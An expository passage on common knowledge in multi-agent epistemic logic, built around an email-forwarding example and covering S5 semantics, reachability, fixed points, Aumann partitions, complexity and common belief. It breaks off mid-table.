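# Common Knowledge in Multi-Agent Epistemic Logic: Announcements, Shared Messages and Forwarding

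## States, indistinguishability and what one agent knows

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with knowledge. Its formulas express who knows what, including what people know about one another's knowledge, and its models determine whether those formulas are true. One of its main notions is common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers have used common knowledge to explain what a convention is, and computer scientists have used it to determine when machines on a network can coordinate.

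People can all know a fact without having common knowledge of it. Suppose that Clare emails Alma and Daniel, and that Alma then forwards the email to Bob. All four now know of Clare's email, but they do not have common knowledge of it. *Common Knowledge in Email Exchanges* (Sietsma and Apt, 2011) starts from a longer version of this exchange. It proves that, however many times the email is forwarded, the four lack common knowledge of it until a single message containing it involves all of them. Even stating what they lack requires a precise account of what one person knows.

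### Three states

A state is one complete way things could be, including which messages people have sent. Let m be Clare's message to Alma and Daniel. We also use m as a formula, which is true when Clare has sent that message. Alma can forward m to Bob only if she has received it, so there are three possible states. In state 0 nobody has sent anything, in state 1 Clare has sent m, and in state 2 Alma has also forwarded m to Bob. The actual state is 2.

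Only Alma can tell all three states apart, because she receives Clare's message and sends the forward herself. Bob receives nothing until the forward arrives, so he cannot tell state 0 from state 1. Clare and Daniel know whether Clare has written, but they receive nothing when Alma forwards the message, so they cannot tell state 1 from state 2. For each actual state, the table lists the states that each person cannot rule out.

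| Actual state | What has happened | Alma | Bob | Clare | Daniel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nobody has sent anything | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Clare has sent m to Alma and Daniel | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | Alma has also forwarded m to Bob | 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The last four columns show the indistinguishability relations. The relation for agent i, written ∼_i, links two states when i has the same information in both. An agent's information is what it has sent and received. (Sietsma and Apt also count the content that an agent held before any email went out, which makes no difference in this example.) Fagin, Halpern and colleagues point out in *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995) that the word "indistinguishable" is a little loose. Bob understands that states 0 and 1 are different situations, but his information isn't enough to tell him which of them he is in.

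Because ∼_i relates states in which agent i has the same information, it is an equivalence relation, meaning that it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. It is reflexive because Bob has the same information in state 0 as in state 0. It is symmetric because if his information in state 0 matches his information in state 1, then the reverse is also true. It is transitive because if his information is the same in a first state and a second, and the same in the second and a third, then it is the same in the first and the third. A vaguer relation, such as "looks about as tall as", is not transitive, because many small differences can add up to a large one.

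An equivalence relation divides the states into separate blocks, and the agent has the same information in every state of a block. Bob's blocks are {0, 1} and {2}. Clare and Daniel both have the blocks {0} and {1, 2}, and each of Alma's blocks holds a single state. Fagin and colleagues get the same structure from a card game. Two players draw one card each from a pack of three, labelled A, B and C, and the third card stays face down. There are six possible deals. A player who holds A can rule out all but the two deals in which he holds A. His blocks depend only on the card in his hand, so reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity follow and don't have to be assumed.

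The model allows only two messages, has no blind copies, and assumes that all recipients get a message at the same moment. Leaving out a possibility amounts to assuming that everyone takes for granted that it doesn't occur, and takes for granted that everyone else does too. If Clare were unsure whether Daniel's address worked, the model would need another state in which her email had reached only Alma.

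### What each person knows

An agent knows a fact when the fact is true in every state that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. In symbols, K_i φ is true in state s exactly when φ is true in every state t with s ∼_i t. The idea goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who wrote the first book on epistemic logic in 1962.

In state 2, Bob can rule out every state except state 2 itself, where m is true, so K_b m holds. In state 1, he cannot rule out state 0, where m is false, so K_b m fails even though Clare has sent the message. Clare and Daniel know m in states 1 and 2, since m is true in both.

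States 1 and 2 must stay separate even though m is true in both, because they differ in what Bob knows, and a state has to record that too. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives another example. Bob is running late for a job interview with Alice, so he leaves a message on the answering machine of their mutual friend Carol, asking her to warn Alice. Carol does not get the message in time, but Bob can't be sure of that. The model therefore needs two states in which the same people arrive on time. In one, Alice has heard that Bob will be late, and in the other she has not.

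For a group G, the formula E_G φ means that every member of G knows φ. This is shared knowledge, which some writers call mutual knowledge. With G = {Alma, Bob, Clare, Daniel}, E_G m is true in state 2, where all four people know m, and false in state 1, where Bob does not know m.

When a group has shared knowledge of a fact, everyone knows it, but they may not know that the others do. Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with traffic lights. Suppose every driver knows that red means stop and green means go, and every driver follows the rule. A driver still has no reason to feel safe at a green light unless she also knows that the others know and follow the rule. Otherwise, for all she knows, another driver may never have learned what red means.

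Since K_i φ is itself a formula, it can go inside another K. For example, K_c K_b m means that Clare knows that Bob knows of her message. In state 2, Clare cannot rule out state 1, where Bob does not know m because he cannot rule out state 0, in which m is false. So in state 2 Clare does not know that Bob knows m. She doesn't know that he is ignorant of it either, because she cannot rule out state 2 itself, where he knows m. Bob can rule out every state except state 2, and Clare knows m there, so K_b K_c m is true. He also knows that Clare doesn't know whether he knows m.

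With four people there are sixteen formulas of the form K_i K_j m, including those where i = j. In state 2 all but two are true. The exceptions are K_c K_b m and K_d K_b m, because neither Clare nor Daniel knows that Bob knows m. E_G E_G m, written E_G^2 m, is therefore false. Everyone knows m, but not everyone knows that everyone knows it. Common knowledge requires E_G^k m for every k, so m is not common knowledge in state 2, since the condition fails at k = 2.

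In state 2 nobody considers state 0 possible, since all four have seen Clare's message. State 0 still has to stay in the model, because in state 2 Clare considers state 1 possible, and in state 1 Bob considers state 0 possible. Without state 0, Bob would know m in state 1, and Clare would then know in state 2 that he knows it.

In the three-state model, Clare's ignorance comes from not being among the recipients of Alma's forward. Every message in the model arrives at once and no one doubts it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give an example where the uncertainty instead comes from email being slow or unreliable. Ann emails Bob about a dinner and Bob reads the email that evening, so he knows about the dinner and knows that Ann knows. Ann cannot assume that he has read it. If Bob replies and Ann reads his reply, she learns that her email got through, but Bob cannot assume that she has read the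 reply. A phone call would work better.

### The principles of S5

The blocks give knowledge three general properties that hold for any fact. First, whatever an agent knows is true. The actual state always lies in the agent's block, so a fact that holds throughout the block holds in the actual state. Fagin and colleagues note that philosophers have taken this principle to be the main difference between knowledge and belief, since people can have false beliefs but cannot know a falsehood.

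The other two properties are positive introspection, which says that an agent who knows something knows that she knows it, and negative introspection, which says that an agent who does not know something knows that she does not. Both hold because every state in a block has the same block around it, so K_i φ is either true throughout the block or false throughout it, and the agent knows which. Together with the truth principle and two rules about reasoning, these principles make up the system called S5.

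Negative introspection is the hardest of these to accept. In state 1 Bob has never heard of Clare's message, yet according to S5 he knows that he does not know of it, which is a strange thing to say if the possibility has never occurred to him. Philosophers have argued against several S5 principles on similar grounds. Fagin and colleagues grant that the arguments are cogent, but reply that no single model of knowledge is right and that different notions suit different uses. The S5 notion seems a reasonable fit for messages, provided that K_i φ means that φ follows from what i has sent and received. It follows from Bob's empty inbox that his inbox leaves open whether Clare has written to the others.

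### Perfect reasoners

The two remaining rules of S5 follow from the definition of K_i and hold whatever the relations are. If an agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then she knows ψ, because ψ is true in every state where φ and the implication are both true. An agent also knows every formula that is true in all states of the model. In the email model, for instance, everybody knows in every state that if Alma has forwarded m, then Clare has sent it.

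As a result, agents in these models know every logical truth and every consequence of what they know. This property is called logical omniscience, and real people don't have it. Someone can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing whether a given thirty-digit number is prime. The idealisation is still routine. In *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, Bozdag and Roy (2025) use the standard semantics to model two contestants on a game show, and note that this makes both contestants logically omniscient.

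*Awareness logic* tries to avoid logical omniscience. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), a recent example, keeps the relation ∼_i but treats the knowledge that comes from it as implicit. A second relation links states that differ only in matters of which the agent is unaware. Chaining steps along the two relations gives a coarser equivalence relation for explicit knowledge. Its blocks contain more states, so fewer facts hold throughout an agent's block.

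The idealisation does little harm in the email story. In state 2 Clare lacks information about the forward, and a perfect reasoner in her place would lack it too, so a real Clare, who reasons less well, is no better off. Formulas that attribute knowledge to somebody should be read more cautiously. K_b K_c m means that Bob has enough information to conclude that Clare knows m, whether or not he ever draws that conclusion.

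### Origins of the concept

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) credits the sociologist Morris Friedell with the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge, in a 1967 technical report. The published version, *On the structure of shared awareness* (1969), has algebraic operators for sentences such as "A thinks B thinks…" and another for complete consensus, which Friedell called "common opinion". In the same year David Lewis gave the first full philosophical account in his book *Convention*. Both accounts concern something weaker than knowledge. Friedell's operators stand for belief, while Lewis's definition, as Vromen stresses in *Reasoning with reasons* (2023), rests on what people have reason to believe. Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate, since nothing guarantees that what it describes is knowledge or even true. In 1976 Robert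 Aumann gave his own definition in a paper that brought the notion to economists and game theorists. Lehmann in 1984 and Halpern and Moses in 1990 then applied it to systems of communicating agents, the setting of Clare's email.

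## The common-knowledge operator as reachability

One false formula, E_G^2 m, showed that the four people in the email story lack common knowledge of m. We can't confirm common knowledge the same way, because E_G^k m must be true for every k and nobody can check infinitely many formulas one by one. Epistemic logicians instead look at which states can be reached from the actual state by following the members' uncertainty from state to state. In a finite model, a short search finds these states.

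### Reachable states

For a group G, the union of the members' relations links two states whenever at least one member cannot tell them apart. For Bob and Clare, it links states 0 and 1 because of Bob, and states 1 and 2 because of Clare. It does not link 0 and 2, because both of them can tell those states apart. So the union is not transitive, even though each agent's own relation is.

The reflexive, transitive closure of a relation adds only the links needed to make it reflexive and transitive. Suppose a relation links two towns whenever a direct bus runs between them. Its closure links two towns whenever a traveller can get from one to the other by bus, with any number of changes. It also links each town to itself, because staying in the same town takes zero bus rides.

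Write ∼_G for the closure of the union of the members' relations. Then s ∼_G t means that one can get from s to t in finitely many steps, each along the relation of some member of G. When this is so, t is reachable for G from s. Different members can supply different steps, and one member can supply several. Common knowledge is truth throughout the reachable states:

C_G φ is true in state s exactly when φ is true in every state t with s ∼_G t.

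C_G φ is defined like K_i φ, with ∼_G in place of ∼_i. Since every step can be reversed, ∼_G is symmetric, which makes it an equivalence relation that divides the states into blocks. C_G therefore obeys the same S5 principles as K_i, including that whatever is common knowledge is true. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use the transitive closure alone, which leaves out paths of zero steps. This makes no difference when the agents' relations are equivalence relations, because each one already relates every state to itself.

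In the email model, m is true in states 1 and 2 and false in state 0. In state 2, the definition gives these results for m.

| Group G | States reachable from state 2 | C_G m in state 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alma, Bob | 2 | true |
| Alma, Clare, Daniel | 1, 2 | true |
| Bob, Clare | 0, 1, 2 | false |
| Alma, Bob, Clare, Daniel | 0, 1, 2 | false |

Alma and Bob can both rule out every state except state 2, so they cannot leave it. Alma, Clare and Daniel can get to state 1 by a step of Clare's or Daniel's, but none of them confuses state 1 with state 0. The path that defeats Bob and Clare is

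2 ∼_c 1 ∼_b 0.

The same path defeats the group of all four, since Bob and Clare belong to it.

Four people can form fifteen groups, counting groups of one. Nine of these have common knowledge of m in state 2. The other six are those that contain Bob and at least one of Clare and Daniel.

### One formula for each path

Defining common knowledge by reachability is equivalent to defining it by the infinite list "everyone knows φ", "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on, because each path corresponds to a formula. A word over G is a finite list of members of G, with repeats allowed. For the word w = i_1 i_2 … i_k, K_w φ is the formula K_{i_1} K_{i_2} … K_{i_k} φ. For the empty word, K_w φ is φ.

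Suppose φ is false at the end of a path s = s_0, s_1, …, s_k, where each step from s_{j−1} to s_j follows the relation of agent i_j. Since φ is false in s_k and i_k cannot tell s_{k−1} from s_k, K_{i_k} φ is false in s_{k−1}. Agent i_{k−1} cannot tell s_{k−2} from s_{k−1}, so K_{i_{k−1}} K_{i_k} φ is false in s_{k−2}. Each step back along the path adds one K to the front of the false formula, so K_w φ = K_{i_1} … K_{i_k} φ is false in s.

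The converse also holds. If K_w φ is false in s, then by the definition of K_{i_1} there is a state s_1 that i_1 cannot tell from s and in which the rest of the formula is false. By the definition of K_{i_2} there is a state s_2 that i_2 cannot tell from s_1 and in which the formula left after removing K_{i_2} is false. After k steps no K is left, so φ is false in s_k.

So C_G φ is true exactly when K_w φ is true for every finite word w over G. The path from state 2 through state 1 to state 0 makes K_c K_b m false in state 2, and the same path with Daniel in Clare's place makes K_d K_b m false there. These are the only two of the sixteen formulas of the form K_i K_j m that are false in state 2. The order of the letters matters, since K_b K_c m is true in state 2 because Bob's only step from there leads back to state 2.

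The formula E_G^k φ is true exactly when K_w φ is true for every word w of length k. With four people there are 64 words of length three. In state 2, K_w m is false for the 18 in which Clare or Daniel comes somewhere before Bob. A path can always stay in the same state for a step, so a failure at one length carries over to every greater length, and each level therefore implies the one below it. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define common knowledge as the conjunction of all these levels, E_G φ ∧ E_G^2 φ ∧ E_G^3 φ ∧ ….

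Fagin and colleagues point out that the match between paths and formulas holds for arbitrary relations, including those that model false beliefs, and not only for S5. The only difference is that the empty word has to be left out when an agent can rule out the actual state.

### Larger groups

Any path open to a group is also open to every larger group that contains it, so if G has common knowledge of φ, every subgroup of G has it too. The reverse fails. In state 2 Alma and Bob have common knowledge of m, and so do Alma, Clare and Daniel. These two groups share Alma and together include all four people, yet the four as a group lack common knowledge of m. Adding a member can remove common knowledge only if the newcomer confuses states that the existing members keep apart. Alma confuses no states in this model, so adding her to a group never removes any common knowledge. Adding Bob to Clare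 and Daniel creates a path to state 0.

Distributed knowledge is what the members could work out by pooling their information. It uses the intersection of their relations instead, so adding members to the group never reduces it. In state 1, for example, Bob and Clare could together work out that Clare has written and that Alma has not forwarded her message, although neither of them knows both facts alone.

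### What members know about their common knowledge

If a group has common knowledge of φ, then each member knows that it does. Suppose C_G φ is true in s, and take any state t that member i cannot tell from s. Every state reachable from t is also reachable from s through t, so φ is true in all of them. Hence C_G φ is true in t too, so K_i C_G φ is true in s. The converse follows from the truth principle for K_i, so the two formulas are equivalent, as Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) note in *Common knowledge revisited*. Therefore neither Alma nor Bob can know that they have common knowledge of m unless the other knows it too.

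Likewise, if C_G φ is false in s, it is false in every state reachable from s, so the group has common knowledge that it lacks common knowledge of φ. In state 2, for example, Bob and Clare both know m, but C_G m is false for the pair in all three states of the model, so they have common knowledge that they lack common knowledge of m.

People outside a group may not know that the group has common knowledge. In state 1, Alma, Clare and Daniel have common knowledge of m, but Bob, whose inbox is empty, does not know that they do. In state 2, Bob has the forward and knows this. He and Alma also have common knowledge of it, which is a formula of the type C_B C_A m, with A = {Alma, Clare, Daniel} and B = {Alma, Bob}.

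### The fixed point

The last few results fit into a single equivalence, which Fagin and colleagues call the fixed-point axiom:

C_G φ ↔ E_G(φ ∧ C_G φ).

A group has common knowledge of φ exactly when every member knows both that φ is true and that the group has common knowledge of φ. Suppose the group has common knowledge of φ at a state s. Every state one step away from s is reachable, so φ and C_G φ are both true there. Conversely, suppose every member knows both at s, and take any path from s with at least one step. Its first step leads to a state where φ and C_G φ are both true, so φ is true wherever the path ends. A path of no steps ends in s itself, where φ is true because the members know it.

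The name comes from reading the equivalence as an equation. Replace C_G φ by an unknown x to get x ↔ E_G(φ ∧ x). Common knowledge is a solution, meaning that the operation on the right returns it unchanged. It is generally not the only solution, since a formula that is false in every state also solves the equation. Nobody knows a falsehood, so both sides are false everywhere. For Alma, Clare and Daniel, with m as φ, there are exactly two solutions, one true in states 1 and 2 and one true nowhere. Common knowledge is the larger of these, and in general C_G φ is true wherever any other solution is true.

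An induction rule gives a practical way to prove that a group has common knowledge. If ψ → E_G(φ ∧ ψ) is true in every state of a model, then so is ψ → C_G φ. When ψ is true in a state, φ and ψ are both true in every state one step away. Since ψ is still true there, both are true after the next step too, and so on along any path.

In the email model, let ψ be the fact that Alma has forwarded m to Bob, which is true only in state 2. Whenever ψ is true, Alma and Bob both know ψ and m. By the rule, they have common knowledge of m in state 2, and we don't need to check nested statements such as "Alma knows that Bob knows that Alma knows m". For Alma, Clare and Daniel, m itself can serve as ψ, because all three know m whenever it is true.

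The rule's premise must be checked in every state, not only the actual one. Let G be all four people, and let m be both φ and ψ. In state 2, m is true and everyone knows it, so m → E_G m is true there, but the four don't have common knowledge of m. The premise fails in state 1, where m is true and Bob does not know it. To derive common knowledge of m from the rule, we would need a fact that guarantees m and that all four know whenever it is true, and they have no such fact.

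Fagin and colleagues prove that adding the axiom and the rule to S5, along with the definition of E_G, gives a system that can prove every formula about knowledge and common knowledge that is true in all S5 models. This is surprising for an operator defined by an infinite conjunction. They take it as a sign that the fixed point is in some way a more fundamental description of common knowledge than the infinite conjunction.

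### Aumann's partitions

Aumann's definition, the one economists mostly use, has no formulas. It treats a fact as an event, the set of states in which the fact holds, so m is the event {1, 2}. Each agent's information is a partition of the states into blocks. One partition is coarser than another if each of its blocks is a union of blocks of the other. The meet of several partitions is the finest partition that is coarser than all of them. A group has common knowledge of an event in state s when the event contains the whole block around s in the meet of the members' partitions.

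One computes the meet by pooling all the members' blocks and merging any two that overlap until none do. Bob's block {0, 1} and Clare's block {1, 2} share state 1, so everything merges into {0, 1, 2}. This block is not contained in the event m, which is {1, 2}, so Bob and Clare lack common knowledge of m. For Alma, Clare and Daniel, the meet has the blocks {0} and {1, 2}. The block containing state 2 is {1, 2}, which is contained in m, so the three have common knowledge of m in that state. Fagin and colleagues stress that this method is convenient because, once one has the meet, a single comparison of two sets replaces infinitely many conditions.

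In the three-card game, each of the two players has three blocks of two deals. Merging both players' blocks puts all six deals in one block, so the players have common knowledge only of what is true in every deal, such as that if one player holds B, the other holds A or C.

The definitions agree because in these models each can be expressed in terms of the blocks of ∼_G. Merging the agents' overlapping blocks joins exactly the states that a path connects, so the meet consists of the ∼_G blocks. The infinite list covers paths of every length. The solutions of the fixed-point equation are the formulas that are true in some collection of ∼_G blocks where φ holds throughout, and false elsewhere. The largest solution is true in all such blocks, which together contain exactly the states where C_G φ is true.

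### How many levels are enough

In the email model, any state is at most two steps from any other, so E_G^2 φ already implies C_G φ for the group of all four. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use chains of states to show that no fixed number of levels is enough in every model. Suppose n + 1 states are in a row, with links that alternate between agents a and b, and φ is true in all of them except the last. The last state is n steps from the first, so for G = {a, b}, E_G^{n−1} φ is true in the first state and E_G^n φ is false. In a chain of the same length where φ is also true in the last state, a and b do have common knowledge of φ.

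A formula built with K operators nested fewer than n deep has the same truth value in the first state of both chains, because evaluating it never reaches the last state. So no finite formula without C can express C_G φ, since for any candidate there is a pair of chains long enough to show that it fails.

Each particular chain is finite, though, and some number of levels is enough within it. Michael Fischer and Neil Immerman showed in 1986 that this is true of every finite-state system, where each agent has only finitely many possible local states. An agent's local state is all the information it has at a moment, and corresponds to one of its blocks. Fagin and colleagues showed that E_G^k φ implies C_G φ for k = 2l − 1. To find l, count the possible local states of each member of G and take the smallest count.

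Their proof takes a shortest path from s to a state where φ is false. No agent can have the same local state at two non-adjacent points on this path, since a single step for that agent would then join them and shorten the path. If one member of the group has l local states, each occurs at most twice on the path, so the path has at most 2l points and 2l − 1 steps. Only one member therefore needs to be finite-state, however many states the others have.

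The bound is often larger than necessary. In the email model Bob has two local states, so the bound is k = 3, but k = 2 is enough. In the card game each player has three local states, so the bound is k = 5, but the longest of the shortest paths has three steps. If the first player holds A and the second holds B, both know that the deal is not B to the first and A to the second. Both know that both know this, but the next level fails. The bound cannot be lowered in general, however. In a chain of 2l states where a cannot tell the first state from the second, the third from the fourth, and so on, a has only l local states, and the two ends are 2l − 1 steps apart.

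Fischer and Immerman's result makes common knowledge easier to define in such systems but no easier to attain. As Fagin, Halpern and colleagues explain in their 1996 paper, if communication is unreliable, the agents cannot attain the required level E_G^k either. Roughly, k is so large that the agents cannot count up to it. Giving them more memory to count higher adds local states, which raises the required k.

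The opposite extreme is a group whose members all have the same information. Halpern and Moses give the example of processors whose knowledge depends only on a shared memory. All the relations are the same, so their union is already transitive and every reachable state is one step away. Anything one processor knows is therefore common knowledge among them all.

### What the operator costs

Common knowledge is stronger than any finite level of "everyone knows", so a logic with the operator C_G is not compact. A logic is compact if a set of formulas has a model whenever each finite part of the set has one. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues show that compactness fails using the infinite set that contains ¬C_G φ together with E_G φ, E_G^2 φ, E_G^3 φ and so on. Any finite part of this set has a highest level n, and it is true at the start of a chain of worlds where φ fails only at the world n + 1 steps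 away. The whole set has no model, because C_G φ is true whenever every level is true.

A finite proof can use only finitely many premises, so no sound system of finite proofs can derive C_G φ from the infinite list of its levels. The completeness result still holds because it concerns only single formulas that are true in all models. But the usual completeness proof, which builds one model for all formulas at once, no longer works, so logicians instead build a separate finite model for each formula.

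Fagin and colleagues describe a method for checking a formula in a given model. It works through the parts of the formula from shortest to longest and marks the states where each is true. This takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula, and the time remains polynomial when the formula contains C_G. Checking can still be slow because models can be large, since n independent yes-or-no facts may need 2^n states.

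Deciding whether a formula is true in any state of any model is harder. This is the satisfiability problem, and its difficulty depends on the number of agents and on whether the formula may contain C:

| Formulas of S5 | Difficulty of satisfiability |
| --- | --- |
| One agent | NP-complete, the same as for ordinary propositional logic |
| Two or more agents, without C | PSPACE-complete: solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and as hard as any such problem |
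| Two or more agents, with C | EXPTIME-complete: solvable in exponential time, and as hard as any such problem |

For one agent, common knowledge is just knowledge, since the agent's own relation is already reflexive and transitive. For two or more, the result in the last row rules out a polynomial-time method for deciding every formula with common knowledge, because polynomial time is known to be strictly weaker than exponential time. The chains suggest why C makes the problem harder. A formula without C constrains only the states within a fixed number of steps, whereas C_G φ constrains every state on every path, however long.

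The problem remains decidable because every satisfiable formula has a model with at most 2^n states, where n is the formula's length. *Reasoning About Common Knowledge with Infinitely Many Agents* (Halpern and Shore, 2018) gives exponential-time procedures for infinite groups as well, provided one can determine, for certain pairs of groups, how many agents belong to one and not the other.

### Barwise's three views

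Several definitions of common knowledge were in use by the late 1970s. Besides those of Lewis and Aumann, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists independent ones by Stephen Schiffer in 1972 and Gilbert Harman in 1977. In the late 1980s the logician Jon Barwise argued that these definitions are not equivalent, though most people who used them had assumed they were.

Barwise compared the endless list, the fixed point and a third account, which he called the shared environment, and concluded that no two of them are equivalent. On the shared-environment account, people have common knowledge of a fact because they are all in a situation that includes the fact and that each of them is aware of, as when two people sit at a table with a lit candle between them. Barwise's version of the fixed point is circular because it defines a situation in which people have common knowledge of φ as one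 in which each of them knows φ and knows that very situation. Ordinary set theory does not allow an object to contain itself in this way, so he modelled the definition in a set theory that does.

In the models used here, the endless list and the fixed point are equivalent, and the proof relies on two assumptions about the agents. Deriving the list from the fixed point requires that an agent who knows that the group has common knowledge of φ also knows everything that follows from it, at every level. Logical omniscience guarantees this. Deriving the fixed point from the list requires that an agent who knows each of infinitely many levels also knows their conjunction. This holds in these models because if every level is true in every state that the agent cannot rule out, then so is their conjunction.

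A real person may fail on both counts. Someone can grasp that a fact is out in the open without ever thinking that Alma knows that Bob knows that Alma knows it. Conversely, if agents can know each level without knowing the conjunction, then "everyone knows all the finite levels" is a further level above the whole list, and there is another above that. In logics too weak to let agents combine separate pieces of knowledge, common belief implies all these further levels, but even together they do not imply common belief.

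Barwise thought that the assumptions needed for the equivalence are false of knowledge, and that the fixed point is the best analysis of what people ordinarily mean by "common knowledge". He used the shared environment instead to explain how people use common knowledge. But he found the assumptions much less implausible for merely having information, at least in finite situations. K_i φ has that sense in the email model, so his objection does not affect the results for m.

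## Why common knowledge implies truth and common belief does not

If a group G has common knowledge of φ, then φ is true (C_G φ → φ). To prove this, suppose C_G φ is true in state s. Then φ is true in every state reachable for G from s. Since s is reachable from itself by a path of no steps, φ is true in s.

The proof uses the reflexive part of the closure, but common knowledge implies truth even without it. For any member i of the group, C_G φ implies K_i φ, which implies φ because ∼_i is reflexive. Sietsma and Apt include the reflexive closure in their definition, but they derive the truth principle in this way, from the fact that every ∼_i is an equivalence relation.

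### Paths of no steps

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues leave out paths of no steps. For a group of knowers, this matters only if the group is empty. An empty group has no steps, so if a path needs at least one, no state is reachable and C_∅ φ is vacuously true for every φ, including contradictions. If paths of no steps count, the actual state is the only reachable one, and C_∅ φ is equivalent to φ. Apt, Witzel and Zvesper (2009), in *Common Knowledge in Interaction Structures*, also require at least one step, but they avoid the problem by assuming that groups are never empty.

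In the reflexive version, C_∅ φ is equivalent to φ. Common knowledge passes to subgroups, and the empty group is a subgroup of every group, so the truth principle C_G φ → φ is the special case C_G φ → C_∅ φ. But the fixed-point axiom C_G φ ↔ E_G(φ ∧ C_G φ) fails for the empty group, since "everyone knows" is vacuously true when there is no one. The axiom C_G φ ↔ φ ∧ E_G C_G φ fixes this and is equivalent to the original for non-empty groups of knowers.

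Little hangs on what the empty group knows. The same choice matters a good deal more for groups whose members can be wrong.

### Common belief

To allow false beliefs, a model must let an agent rule out the actual state. B_i φ, "agent i believes φ", is true in s when φ is true in every state that i considers possible in s. Logicians usually put three conditions on these relations:

- They are serial: in every state, the agent considers at least one state possible.
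- They are transitive, as before.
- They are Euclidean: if the agent considers t and u possible in s, then in t she considers u possible.

Serial, transitive and Euclidean accessibility relations give consistent beliefs, positive introspection and negative introspection, respectively. The resulting logic is called KD45. It does not require the relations to be reflexive, so an agent's beliefs can be false.

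A group G has common belief in φ, written CB_G φ, when φ is true in every state reachable in one or more steps, where each step leads to a state that some member considers possible. The following model has two agents, a and b, and two states, of which u is the actual one.

| State | Is p true? | a considers possible | b considers possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u (actual) | no | v | v |
| v | yes | v | v |

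Both relations are serial, transitive and Euclidean. Every path of one or more steps from u ends in v, where p is true. In u, each agent therefore believes p, believes that the other believes it, and so on at every level. They have common belief in p even though p is false in u. They could not detect the mistake from their beliefs alone. Cases like this are why David Lewis regretted the name "common knowledge", since people can share good reasons for believing something false.

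Suppose we also count zero-step paths for believers. State u is then reachable from itself, so a and b no longer have common belief in p in u. The new operator is equivalent to φ ∧ CB_G φ, so it implies φ by stipulation and not because of anything about the agents' minds. Awkwardly, the new operator holds of p in v, so in u both a and b believe that they have common belief in p, and they are wrong only because p is false. Ågotnes (2026), in *Common Belief Revisited*, proves that with the reflexive closure the common belief of KD45 agents obeys exactly the logic S4, which has the truth principle and positive introspection but not negative introspection.

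Even without the stipulation, common belief in φ guarantees that φ is true if at least one member of the group cannot be wrong about φ. CB_G φ implies that every member believes φ, so if φ were false, every member would be mistaken.

### Which principles survive

The table compares common knowledge among S5 agents with common belief among KD45 agents. Both are defined over paths of at least one step. C stands for either operator, for a group of two or more agents.

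| Principle | Common knowledge | Common belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth: Cφ → φ | holds | fails |
| Consistency: Cφ → ¬C¬φ | holds | holds |
| Positive introspection: Cφ → CCφ | holds | holds |
| Negative introspection: ¬Cφ → C¬Cφ | holds | fails |
| C(Cφ → φ) | holds | holds |

Common belief can fail negative introspection even when each agent's own beliefs satisfy it. Suppose that in the actual state, agent a considers only state v possible, where p is true, and agent b considers only state w possible, where p is false. In v both agents consider only v possible, and in w both consider only w possible. In the actual state they lack common belief in p, because b believes p is false. But a believes that they have common belief in p, because they do have it in v. They therefore lack common belief that they lack common belief in p. This cannot happen with knowledge, because a could not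 rule out the actual state.

The last row of the table is the part of the truth principle that still holds for common belief. A group's common beliefs can be false, but the group commonly believes that they are true. By the Euclidean condition, if an agent considers a state possible, the agent also considers it possible in that state. Every state reachable in one or more steps is therefore reachable from itself, so the truth principle holds there. The principle can fail only at the starting state, as it did at u.

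Ågotnes shows that these principles are still missing something, and that what is missing depends on the number of agents. With two agents, among any three reachable states there are two that can both be reached from a single reachable state. One of the two agents takes the first step on the path to each of the three, so two of the paths begin with a step by the same agent. By the Euclidean condition, that agent, at the first state on one of these paths, considers the first state on the other possible, so both destinations are reachable from there. This can fail with three agents. If each agent considers only one state possible, a different one for each agent, and everyone in each of those states considers only that state possible, then no reachable state leads to two of the three.

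For n agents, the corresponding principle concerns n + 1 reachable states. Ågotnes proves that adding it to consistency, positive introspection, C(Cφ → φ) and the basic rules of reasoning gives a complete logic of common belief for every n ≥ 2. The language of this logic has only one operator, for the common belief of all the agents. The logician Andreas Herzig had conjectured that the principle about n + 1 states wasn't needed. The conjecture fails for any fixed n ≥ 2 but holds if the number of agents is left open.

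### A message and its content

Knowledge cannot be false, but it is still easy to misjudge what a group has common knowledge of. Sietsma and Apt treat a message's content as an uninterpreted note, so the truth of m depends only on whether the message was sent, not on what Clare wrote. Their results are therefore about common knowledge that people have sent messages.

Suppose Clare's message is "The office is closed tomorrow", and let q be the proposition that the office will be closed tomorrow. Once Clare has sent the message, she, Alma and Daniel have common knowledge of m. But they have common knowledge of q only if q is true in every state they can reach, and those states may include one in which Clare sent the message by mistake or to deceive.

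If m → q were also common knowledge, both m and m → q would be true in every reachable state, so q would be too, and q would be common knowledge. Sietsma and Apt suggest adding an implication of this kind for each note that has a meaning. One reason to accept m → q is that Clare sends only what she knows, which gives m → K_c q and hence m → q. Honesty is not enough, because an honest sender can be mistaken. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, calls an announcement truthful when the speaker believes it, and points out that a truthful announcement can be false. If the group has common knowledge only that Clare is honest, her message gives them common knowledge only that she believes the office will be closed.

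It is also not enough that Clare sends only what she knows and that everyone knows this about her. Suppose there are three states, and Clare has sent m in all of them.

| State | What is the case | Alma cannot rule out | Clare cannot rule out | Daniel cannot rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (actual) | The office will be closed, and Daniel knows Clare to be reliable | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 |
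| 2 | The office will be closed, but Daniel has doubts about Clare | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | The office will be open, and Clare has sent the note anyway | 3 | 3 | 2, 3 |

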